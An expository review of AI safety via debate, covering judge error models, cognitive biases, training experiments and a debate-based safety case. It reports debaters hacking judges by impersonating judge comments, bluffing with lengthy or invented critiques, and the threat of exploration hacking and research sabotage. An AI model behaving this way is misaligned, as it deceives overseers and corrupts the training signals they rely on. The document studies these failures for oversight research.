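| Moves | Finished debates | Alice wins with a false claim | Alice wins with a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 98% |
| 2 | 100 | 15% | 84% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 29% | 40% |
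| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 0.07% |

By the time debates are six moves long, the result has almost nothing to do with who is right, because Bob moves last and can nearly always steer the debate to an ending that the judge wrongly decides in his favor. As long as the error rates are small, each extra pair of moves multiplies them by about 10. For a six-move debate to be about 99% reliable, the judge could get only about one finished debate in 100,000 wrong.

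This model is probably too pessimistic because it spreads the mistakes evenly over the tree, whereas the point of recursive debate is that the last step is much easier than the original question. The judge in the prime count, for example, makes no mistakes. But a longer debate helps only if the final steps get easier faster than the opportunities for error increase.

### Errors that point the same way

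The digit experiment by Irving and colleagues gives a small example of strong players finding a judge's weak spots. When the image classifier saw random pixels, its errors were spread fairly haphazardly over the digits, but the lies that succeeded in debate were concentrated on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the honest debater could not show that a spot was blank where an 8 would have a stroke. A missing argument (premise 3) produced the wrong verdict, and even a good judge might have given the same verdict from six pixels.

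*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts the same pattern when AI systems do safety research, with optimization pressure concentrating their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

The best-known worry about human judges is belief bias. Irving and colleagues cite some evidence that tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predict who has it, and that people who are good at thinking up alternative versions of a premise tend to have less of it. They also cite evidence that instructing people to focus on what they know instead of what they believe can raise their scores on science tests. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Developers could use findings like these to choose and instruct judges, though none of the findings comes from people judging a debate between two AI systems.

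Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied such debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They took four detective stories with known solutions and had one language model accuse the culprit and another accuse an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, by making them longer, filling them with jargon, adding fallacies, or relying on information the judge had met early on. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

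The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The culprit's accuser used it in half of the rewritten debates and the other side used it in the rest, so the shift reflects the rhetoric and not the facts of the case. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect on its own.

Liu and colleagues did not test optimal play. They left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so nobody pointed out the fallacy or complained about the padding. A good Bob would have done so, and it might have worked. The 88 people who correctly identified the side using the rhetoric chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But a good Alice would also have done better than these models, which were following instructions and had not been trained against human judges. The rewritten debates were selected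 only for swaying at least one of six language-model judges in the intended direction and none in the other.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. I would be surprised if order alone caused this gap. Each story had a fixed speaking order, so the two figures also come from different pairs of stories.

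A much larger study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), looked at persuasion without an opponent. It collected 18,978 conversations in which an AI system or a person tried to change someone's view or get them to donate. On political issues, AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. The number of checkable claims in a conversation best predicted persuasion. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied.

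People who hear only one side are poor at filtering out falsehoods. Debate was designed for this situation, and Bob has to do almost all of the filtering. The rules may help him a little. When AI had to write messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters coached against it. Short turns limit the length of both sides' messages, but they don't make the remaining claims more accurate.

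### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, asks whether a debate could tolerate systematic errors if nobody knows where they are. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. Irving then lets Bob pick a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ, and whenever the debate puts one of them to the judge, Bob may supply the answer himself.

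Bob can use this to correct the judge's mistakes, so Alice can't win by exploiting them. He can also replace good answers with bad ones. If both debaters have unlimited computation, Alice therefore wins exactly when she has an argument that is robust to errors on an ε-fraction of questions.

In the last section's example, 66 of 99 papers support a claim. Suppose μ is the uniform distribution over the 99 questions about what each paper shows. With ε = 5%, Bob can change four answers, but he needs to change 17 to overturn the majority, so most papers would still support the claim. But changing one answer is enough to break a proof with 99 steps.

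The result depends on the choice of μ. Suppose we know that people are right about 99% of the questions they normally meet. The debaters could steer the judge toward strange questions that all belong to the other 1%, where that accuracy rate is no reason to trust the judge. A μ that covers too many questions also gives Bob too much power. If μ is an even draw from 10,000 questions that include the 99 about the papers, ε = 1% lets him change 100 answers, including all 99 that matter. Wei Dai raises this objection in a comment on the post, using the example of whether a given computer program ever halts. The questions relevant to any one program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs.

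The alternative is to let μ be the distribution of questions that trained debaters put to the judge. Developers can observe this distribution, but they would still have to assume that people correctly answer nearly all questions drawn from it.

Bob's set may also be too large to write down, so *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* borrows from cross-examination. The system saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, near the start of the debate. For each question, a fresh copy of Cliff decides whether Bob may rewrite the answer, and the judge samples questions from μ to check that Cliff doesn't allow too many rewrites. Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving leaves that problem open.

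Wei Dai also asked how anyone could choose ε by experiment when many questions have no known answer to compare with. Irving replied that if we know μ, we can spend more on a sample of questions, using larger teams with more expertise and time, and see how often the ordinary judges were wrong. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then lower it a bit. He admitted that this second option "isn't amazing". It sets ε by whether the system still makes progress, which gives no information about how often the judges err.

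### A perfect judge who runs out of time

Premise 3 can fail even if the judge makes no mistakes about what he sees. Kovařík and Carey study this with a toy model called feature debate. In the model, the world is a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The question asks for a quantity f that depends on the features, such as whether a trip is possible (1) or not (0). Both debaters know every feature and state their answers a₁ and a₂ at the same time. They then take turns revealing features, N each. The model leaves out lies about features, which wouldn't help a debater because the opponent could point them out and the judge could check.

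The judge knows how likely each possible world was at the start and updates on what he learns. If his final estimate of f is f̂, the first debater's payoff is

|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|.

Each debater is therefore trying to be closer than the other to what the judge will end up believing.

If f depends on at most N features, the true answer wins, because either debater could reveal all of them without help. If f depends on even one more, the winning answer can be as wrong as possible, and for some questions it is off by one half on average. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of questions that cause problems for debate.

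- Some are unfair to one side. Suppose a trip to Bali is possible only if 10 conditions hold, each as likely as not, and all 10 do hold. With five turns each, the honest debater shows that five of them hold while the other debater talks about beaches. The judge gives the remaining five a 1 in 32 chance of all holding. The optimal answer for both debaters is therefore about 3%, and the truth is 100%.
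- Others stay unsettled until the last fact. If the question is whether an odd number of conditions hold, the judge stays at 50% until he has seen every one of them, and 50% is the winning answer.
- Others allow stalling. A debater brings up an unlikely problem that happens to have an equally unlikely fix. The opponent has to spend a turn on the fix, or several turns if it is complicated, and may have no time left for the original question.

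These failures are largely due to the model's simplicity. Its judge treats the facts as if they were chosen at random and ignores who chose them. A shrewder judge would notice that the debater arguing against Bali needed only one failed condition and never produced one. The debaters also can't make general claims. If Alice could say "all 10 conditions hold", Bob would have to name one that didn't. With such claims, the debaters could also settle the odd-or-even question in about four rounds by repeatedly halving the list, as in the prime count. Kovařík and Carey think high-level claims like these are critical for debate to work.

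The model gives better results when each fact is independent evidence about the answer. Each fact then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed factor, and each debater presents their strongest facts. For example, suppose the judge starts at even odds. A claim has 20 small points in its favor, which each double the odds, and three large points against it, which each divide the odds by eight. Together, these points make the claim 2,048 times as likely to be true as false.

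| Turns for each debater | Odds from the points in favor | Odds from the points against | Winning answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 1 to 512 | 1.5% |
| 9 | 512 to 1 | 1 to 512 | 50% |
| 15 | 32,768 to 1 | 1 to 512 | 98.5% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 1 to 512 | 99.95% |

A short debate favors the side with a few strong points over the side with many weak ones. But if both debaters begin with their best points, no later point can be stronger, so the judge can work out when the losing side can no longer catch up and it is safe to stop.

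Kovařík and Carey also prove a guarantee for questions where some features matter much more than others. It assumes that each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before it, and that each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature. After each debater has taken N turns, the error is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L measures how much f can vary and ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. With 25 turns each, this bound is about 3% of L.

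They leave biased judges to future work and suggest modeling one as a judge who starts with the wrong probabilities. More argument corrects that bias much more easily than it corrects belief bias, which affects how the judge weighs every argument. If the judge in the table starts at 32 to 1 against the claim, a full debate still brings him to 64 to 1 in favor. If he instead gives each favorable point only half its proper weight, so that two points double the odds rather than quadruple them, the full debate brings him only to 2 to 1 in favor.

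### Truths without an argument the judge can check

Halving and general claims let debate handle many questions, but they need claims that the judge can understand. An AI system might predict correctly that a patient will relapse because it has learned from 10 million medical records. If the prediction relies on an average over those records, the debaters can repeatedly halve them until the dispute is about one patient. But the system may instead rely on thousands of weak cues that have no names. Alice can then know that her answer is right without having an argument that the judge could follow.

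Irving and colleagues worry that many judgments depend on weighing several lines of evidence, whereas a debate follows only one. One debater can summarize the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the parts simply add up, but might not otherwise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, the forum version of the paper on automated safety research, says that debate has no good solution for correlated evidence.

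An argument may also need concepts that the judge doesn't have. If the concept is the free functor, he can work through a chain of definitions, because mathematicians have made the rules explicit. But people often reason with complex concepts that nobody has formalized, and then the judge has no explicit rules to check the argument against.

The last worry is about methods of reasoning that people haven't discovered yet. If Alice argued from a clinical trial before a judge who had never heard of probability, she would first have to convince him that statistical inference is sound, and she might fail. Today's judges could be in the same position with respect to methods that are still undiscovered.

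Even an argument made of simple steps can be hard to judge as a whole. Irving and colleagues describe a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can hold only three in mind at a time. In theory, a judge with this limit can still settle any problem in PSPACE, but they suspect that real people working this way would make more mistakes.

When a true answer has no argument the judge can check, the game still has a value, and some other answer may win. Ideally the winner would be a justified admission of ignorance. Irving and colleagues regard that outcome as fine and a successful lie as potentially disastrous. But the judge may be unable to tell a debater who can't explain a true answer from one whose answer is false.

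Christiano and Barnes have worked on imitative generalization, a response to the problem of knowledge learned from data. One searches for a set of notes, z, that people find plausible and that would help them predict the data, instead of training a network directly on the data. Formally, z should maximize log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z), where P stands for people's own probabilities and each yᵢ is the correct output for the input xᵢ. People, or a model that imitates them, then use the notes to answer new questions. For a translation system, the notes might be a dictionary and a grammar, and Alice could cite an entry instead of appealing to her intuition. If good notes exist, this would supply many of the missing arguments. But the notes might be too long for anyone to read, in which case people would need debate or amplification to evaluate them. Some of what a network learns may also not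 fit into notes at all.

Contested moral questions are harder still. Irving and colleagues concede that one can believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They ask whether anyone can argue people out of mistaken moral sentiments. They suggest choosing a subject on which people's isolated answers tend to be biased and testing whether debates of two or three steps reduce the bias. But this test requires someone to decide which answers count as biased. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) ran into this difficulty with subjective questions. Prior beliefs significantly influenced the judge, a language model, and the design gave no way to measure its accuracy.

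### Two readings of the equilibrium answer

The debate game's equilibrium answer can be understood in two ways. On the evidential reading, it is evidence about a separate truth, much as a medical test result is evidence about whether a patient has a disease. On the constitutive reading, the judge's idealized judgment is the equilibrium answer itself, and there is no further fact for it to match.

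On the evidential reading, we can calculate how strongly Alice's victory supports her claim. With the 2% judge and two moves, she wins 84% of the time with a true claim and 15% of the time with a false one. If we thought her claim had an even chance of being true, her victory should raise that to about 84%. If we started at 10%, it should raise it only to 38%. With four moves, an even chance rises to 58%, and with six it stays at 50%.

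Someone who takes this reading must accept that the equilibrium answer is false when debaters exploit a biased judge, and that the error may not be visible within the game. If the result changes when the debaters swap turns, that is a warning, but a bias that favors the same answer in either order would pass this check. Confidence in the answer has to come from outside the game, for example from testing the judge on questions whose answers we already know. Those tests are most convincing for similar questions, but debate is meant for questions that nobody can answer yet.

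Under the constitutive reading, the exploited bias must count as part of the judge's idealized view. This is less absurd than it sounds, because Bob was free to expose the trick. If telling the judge "you believe this only because she said it first" would have changed his mind, Bob would have said it, and Alice would have lost. The biases that remain are those that survive the best criticism the rules allow, and perhaps some of them are better described as the judge's values.

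I don't think this defense works for most of the errors in this section. Out of a million possible finished debates, a judge with a 2% error rate gets about 20,000 wrong, and optimal play may lead to one of those. He might well withdraw that verdict if he reread the transcript a week later, so it would be strange to call it his considered view. A defender can change the rules to make him reread the transcript, or work through a checklist before ruling, which Liu and colleagues recommend testing. But we would choose those rules because they improve judging, and that standard comes from outside the game.

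When a question has a factual answer, the constitutive reading also replaces it with a question about the judge. If the judge believes that 9 is prime, the equilibrium answer is that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. An idealized account of this judge's opinions doesn't help someone who wants to know the number of primes. For factual questions, the evidential reading is therefore better, and the definition is useful only as far as premises 2 and 3 hold.

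For questions of value, it is less clear whether the equilibrium answer is true or only what the judge accepts. If there is no moral truth apart from what people would endorse on reflection, an answer that wins against every objection is a reasonable candidate for what they would endorse. I would still want the winning answer to stay the same when the debaters swap turns or reword their arguments, and when a few of the judge's answers change. Irving's rule that lets Bob overwrite some answers is a formal version of the last condition. A winning answer that fails these tests depends more on how the debate went than on what the judge values.

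### What else the winning arguments convey

Both readings concern only the answer. A debater who wins with a true answer can still choose, frame and order her facts to also leave the judge with an impression of something else, as the bridge example from Holland and colleagues illustrates.

All four premises can hold while this happens, because she wins with a correct answer and the judge's verdict is right. Holland and colleagues therefore distinguish honesty about the claim under debate from the safety of the whole interaction. This doesn't affect the equilibrium answer to a single question, since the definition keeps only the answer and not the transcript. But a person who judges many debates remembers some of what he read, and by the later debates he may no longer be the same judge whose idealized conclusion the first debate was meant to define.

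## Whether trained debaters come near the equilibrium

Nobody can work backwards through every possible debate in English, so the equilibrium answer to an ordinary question is unknown. Researchers therefore prompt or train language models to play the debate game on questions whose answers they already know. These tests measure how well approximate play works before one particular judge. They don't establish how close the play was to optimal, because the correct answer can win when the opposing debater misses a lie that would have beaten it, and a false answer can win under optimal play, which also exploits the judge's errors.

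There is a standard way to measure how far two debaters are from equilibrium. Let u(A, B) be Alice's chance of winning when she uses strategy A and Bob uses strategy B. Freeze Bob and train a new Alice against him, then freeze the old Alice and train a new Bob against her. The gap is

max over A′ of u(A′, B) − min over B′ of u(A, B′),

and it is zero only at an equilibrium. Suppose Alice wins 60% of debates, a new Alice wins 66% against the old Bob, and a new Bob holds the old Alice to 51%. The gap is 15 points, and the value of the game lies between 51% and 66%. This assumes that the new debaters found the best possible replies. Real training may not find them, so the true range could be wider.

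### Results up to 2024

In their digit experiment, Irving and colleagues could use a search program to get close to optimal play. Debaters who write in English have far too many possible statements for a search like that.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several early language experiments that used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) then got good results with language models in debates where only the debaters could read the text.

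*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that this advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, so some of the gain probably came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) gave weaker judges the whole problem in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Debate had a smaller lead there over consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer without an opponent.

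In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model by having it debate copies of itself. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a co-author says that debate was the only method they tested where stronger debaters made verdicts significantly more accurate. The researchers also trained their judge to be well calibrated, because an earlier AI judge had sided with a lone consultant about 90% of the time.

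The researchers assigned each debater an answer, which was wrong half the time. Their result therefore shows that judges can learn more from better debaters, but not that training leads a debater to choose true answers. The definition of the equilibrium answer depends on which answer a debater chooses.

### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind let Alice choose. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both Alice and Bob on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed during training. On its own, the judge solves 66.7% of the held-out test problems. The debaters' model starts slightly below that score and soon exceeds it.

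1. Alice writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads it and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favor, and Bob gets the rest. If she wins six votes, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

Both debaters can reason privately before they write. The baseline is the same training without Bob. Another run rewards Alice for matching the true answers, which gives a rough upper bound. In the other runs, the true answers are used only to measure the results.

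| Source of Alice's reward | Highest accuracy on held-back problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads her solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads her solution and Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling, although the gain was only two points. The more important result is that, without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising after the peak while her accuracy fell. She had learned judge hacking, which means winning the verdict by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. She declared problems flawed, used authoritative language, and inserted fake comments from the judge or Bob. These impersonations appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

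With Bob in the game, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. The judge's verdicts also stayed reliable for much longer, measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the truth and 0 for guessing. On questions with no known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy peaks, so staying near the peak is more useful than two extra points.

Kenton and colleagues also tried two remedies that don't use an opponent. Showing the judge two solutions to compare led to faster hacking than the baseline, and making Alice number her steps lowered her peak accuracy.

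### When Bob hacks the judge

In early runs with no limit on critique length, Bob wrote more and more and won almost every debate because the judge favored long critiques. Kenton and colleagues then set a limit of between 50 and 150 words, depending on the run, and their main results depend on such limits. They think judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

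Under the limit, Bob pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he still quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training he rarely did, because he received no reward when Alice won.

According to Kenton and colleagues, a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026) found that training on debates about easier mathematics problems raised Alice's accuracy but also taught Bob to fool the judge with spurious critiques. Alice can improve while the judge gets worse because her incentive to be right depends only on how much more often her right solutions win than her wrong ones.

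| Bob's play | Right solutions that win | Wrong solutions that win | Judge's accuracy | Alice's advantage from being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest critiques | 90% | 40% | 75% | 50 points |
| Frequent bluffs | 30% | 10% | 60% | 20 points |
| Bluffs that always work | 0% | 0% | 50% | none |

In the middle row, the judge rejects most of her good work, but she still does better by solving the problem. In the last row, nothing she writes makes a difference, so training no longer teaches her mathematics. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, their post summarizing the DeepMind work, that accuracy collapsed when Bob had no word limit.

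That collapse may have brought the debaters closer to the equilibrium. If long bluffs reliably fool the judge, Bob's optimal strategy is to write long bluffs, and better training will only improve his bluffs. The remedy is to change the rules or the judge, which also changes the equilibrium answer.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie, because after training, developers would keep only Alice's first answer and discard his critique. This fits the definition of the equilibrium answer, which also excludes the transcript. They compare Bob to a defense attorney who makes the strongest case available whether or not his client is guilty. But they concede that the word limit may stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake, which the judge would then miss.

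A separate experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that the judge is part of the problem. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they trained him on fixed solutions and based his reward on the true answers. He improved only slowly when his reward instead depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdict is hard to change or that its votes are too noisy to learn from.

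### One critique or several rounds

In theory, extra turns let a judge settle harder questions. The clearest evidence that they add little comes from models that were prompted to debate but not trained to. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) extends *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model proposes a solution, a second copy agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is correct. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions and is 1 for a perfect judge.

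| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Solution and author's defense | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
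| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Where debate helps, one critique does about as well as the full debate. Elasky and colleagues count improvements in five of the eight rows, but their baseline is a judge who reads both the solution and its author's defense of it, and that defense often makes the judge worse. When the baseline is a judge who reads only the solution, debate clearly helps in four rows, and the gain for gpt-oss in mathematics disappears.

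A commenter worried that macro-F1 might favor debate because judges in consultancy agree too readily. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures, which were still 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points higher than consultancy's in the same five rows.

The commenter also said the method sounded more like a "scaffolded grader" than adversarial debate, since the critic may agree. Elasky and colleagues accepted that it isn't adversarial. This probably explains part of the result, because a rebuttal has little to correct when the critic has no reason to bluff.

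Later turns can matter when the players are under pressure to win. Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from letting Alice reply to Bob with their usual judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, and Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solution. Adding Alice's rebuttal kept the judge more reliable than it was with Bob's critique alone, and Alice's accuracy came close to the level reached with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. Her rebuttals also used bold type, capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

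In 2026, the scalable oversight team at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a more mixed answer by sampling arguments from a model instead of training debaters. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the debates. The team could then work backwards through this small tree of debates and vary how hard each player tried to win. The samples cost about $500 per question, and the study covered only 28 questions.

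On programming problems, picking the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critique reversed this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, but lowered accuracy on formal proofs in Lean. Giving the author more thinking tokens explained the gains on the proofs but not on the other tasks.

These findings are compatible, because a single critique may be enough to label the work of models that nobody has trained to exploit the judge, while a rebuttal can help once Bob has learned to bluff. But all of these debates are very short, and none splits a claim into subclaims, so they don't test the theorems about debates whose length grows with the size of the question.

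### Whether both debaters have to improve

Arcadia Alignment found no significant overall gain from selecting stronger critiques or rebuttals. Choosing good solutions against an ordinary critique gave nearly all the benefit. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, call it essential to train the critic, Bob, alongside Alice. In their preliminary runs, debates with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline or did worse.

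Game theory gives a reason to agree with Kenton and colleagues when training runs long enough. Let J(a, c) be the judge's score for solution a after critique c. If Bob never changes, Alice's reward for a is the average of J(a, c) over the critiques he would write. This is a fixed function of her solution, as it is when the judge reads the solution alone. Bob's critiques may make the function harder to exploit, but Alice can still learn how to exploit it. If Bob also learns, he can start criticizing a trick as soon as it begins to work.

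Arcadia Alignment's experiment may not have applied enough pressure to show this. Its critic draws 10 critiques at random from the pool of 50, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one that hurts Alice most. The chance that the strongest critique in the pool is among them is only

1 − (49/50)¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

The pool also contains only critiques that an untrained model would write, while training can produce new ones. However, the evidence from Kenton and colleagues comes from preliminary runs. Their fixed critics were models accessed through an API, so they may have differed from a trained Bob in other ways besides being fixed.

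According to a follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post, averaging the judge's scores over extra critiques helped a great deal, but selecting the strongest critique added little in most settings. Some of the apparent benefit of competition may therefore come from averaging out noise in the judge's verdicts.

### How able the judge has to be

Irving and colleagues expected debate to work only above some threshold of judging ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that it works only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks what the critic says instead of summarizing it.

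A review of transcripts supports the second condition. In full debates, the judges that benefited had checked for themselves in 91% to 100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers examined. For gpt-oss-20B on programming problems, the rate was 82% in consultancy but only 31% in debate. In debate, it seems to have taken the critic's disagreement as testimony.

Even the better judges depend heavily on the critic. Elasky and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-35B had a recall (the share of cases it labels correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the difference is probably because questions that mislead a critic are also harder for the judge, but Elasky and colleagues still think the judge is probably often accepting the critic's view without scrutiny.

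In one of Arcadia Alignment's examples, the judge is right by accident. A program uses a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. After a weak critique that included no case where the formula was wrong, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique included the claim that, for a walk starting in the middle of three points in a line, the answer is 4 but the formula gives 6, and the judge's estimate fell to 0%. The correct answer is 5, so the judge was right to reject the program but relied on a critique that contained an error.

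The true answer is 5. The first step always reaches one end. From there, every two steps have an even chance of reaching the other end, so getting there takes four more steps on average. So the formula is wrong, but so is the counterexample that persuaded the judge. The judge had to answer with a single word and could not write out a calculation. If the formula had given 5, the same critique could have turned the judge against a correct program.

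The minimum ability also depends on the rules, since a rebuttal made up for much of the weakness of Kenton and colleagues' impaired judge. Elasky and colleagues have only eight combinations of task and models, too few to separate the two conditions from general ability or to locate a threshold. The critic and judge in each of their pairs also come from the same model family, so they may share blind spots.

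### Whether training settles down

Two debaters can have a steady win rate without having reached equilibrium. Both may still be improving at the same speed, or cycling through the same strategies, as rock-paper-scissors players do when each keeps switching to whatever beats the other's latest move.

To check for this, Kenton and colleagues matched each version of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Bob stopped improving at around 25% of the way through training, while Alice kept getting better against a fixed Bob until about 40%. After that, neither made consistent progress, and there was no clear sign of cycling.

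This is encouraging, but a much weaker test than measuring the gap. The opponents came from the same training run and were at most 5% of its length apart. A new Bob trained only to beat the final Alice might find a weakness that none of them had found. To train stably, debate also needed the word limit and a learning rate a quarter of the baseline's.

Prover-estimator debate has a theorem about its equilibrium but far less experimental support. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe the first attempt to train language models to debate this way. They used Llama models with 1 billion parameters for both roles, and later models with 3 and 8 billion, on questions from QuALITY. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced human judgment at the end of each debate.

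Training achieved very little. In the main run, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice's reward was mostly negative, and her outputs barely differed from the original model's. In a sample transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims were mostly unrelated to the claims they were meant to support, and Bob gave nearly everything a probability of about 50%.

Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way language models learn. That may be right, but these runs can't establish it. Training lasted at most 100 rounds in the main experiment, and Alice learned only in every fifth round, so she had at most 20 updates. Models this small also struggle to break down a question about a long text, even without an opponent.

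Guan and Hou also used a different game from the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, where Bob loses whatever Alice gains and the stakes rise each round. They trained Bob directly on the larger models' verdicts about each subclaim and rewarded Alice partly for reaching correct final answers. Alice also barely changed during training, so the results tell us little about where successful training would lead. Guan and Hou say that their results don't refute the protocol. Their debates were shallow and didn't test obfuscated arguments.

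### What a safety case would need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (May 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out what developers would have to show before relying on a system trained this way. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In this one, an AI agent does research for an AI company inside an offline data center. It works for about 12 hours, sends back a paper, and then the company resets the data center. The worry is that the agent might sabotage the research. The argument makes four claims:

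1. Training has brought the agent close to a global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During use, continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly larger fraction ε.
4. With an error rate of at most ε, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The results on stability bear on claim 1, where the sketch's main concern is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain winning strategies so that training can't reinforce them. Bob might never use a good counterargument that he doesn't want people to know about, and the debate would then converge on the wrong outcome. The institute's researchers say they don't yet know how to rule this out. One idea they propose is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further to see whether her reward drops, which is half of the test for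 the gap.

Kenton and colleagues ran a related but easier test by instructing Alice to give wrong answers. She soon learned to ignore the instruction because solving the problem won more debates, and her peak accuracy was similar to that of an Alice with normal instructions. The same happened in the baseline without Bob. But a model can easily learn to ignore an instruction that lowers its reward. A model that deliberately underperformed during training would be a harder case, and Kenton and colleagues leave learned misbehavior to future work.

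Claim 1 also requires that training can find the equilibrium in a realistic amount of time. The sketch supports this with a result about simple games whose strategies fit in a table, which it calls weak evidence. Guan and Hou failed to get learning started, which makes the lack of strong evidence more apparent but doesn't show that training can't find the equilibrium in a realistic time.

Claim 2 requires the trained debaters to give nearly the same answers as a full debate in which people judge every possible line of argument, and it requires the answers from that full debate to be mostly true. The second requirement depends on human judges without large systematic errors. In practice a model would imitate these judges, so the imitation must be free of such errors too. According to the sketch, good human input is likely to be among the hardest parts of the case. The sketch proposes trial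 debates on questions with known answers, but notes that good results in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects.

The 2026 training experiments used only AI judges, so they don't measure human error. They do show that models can quickly learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, and that an opponent can slow this down. They also conflict with the sketch's requirement that both debaters be honest at equilibrium. In Kenton and colleagues' game, Bob is rewarded only for convincing the judge that Alice is wrong, so he has to mislead the judge whenever she is right. Developers might be able to relax the honesty requirement for Bob, since the rest of the safety case relies mainly on the accuracy of the agent's answers, but they would have to state and defend that change.

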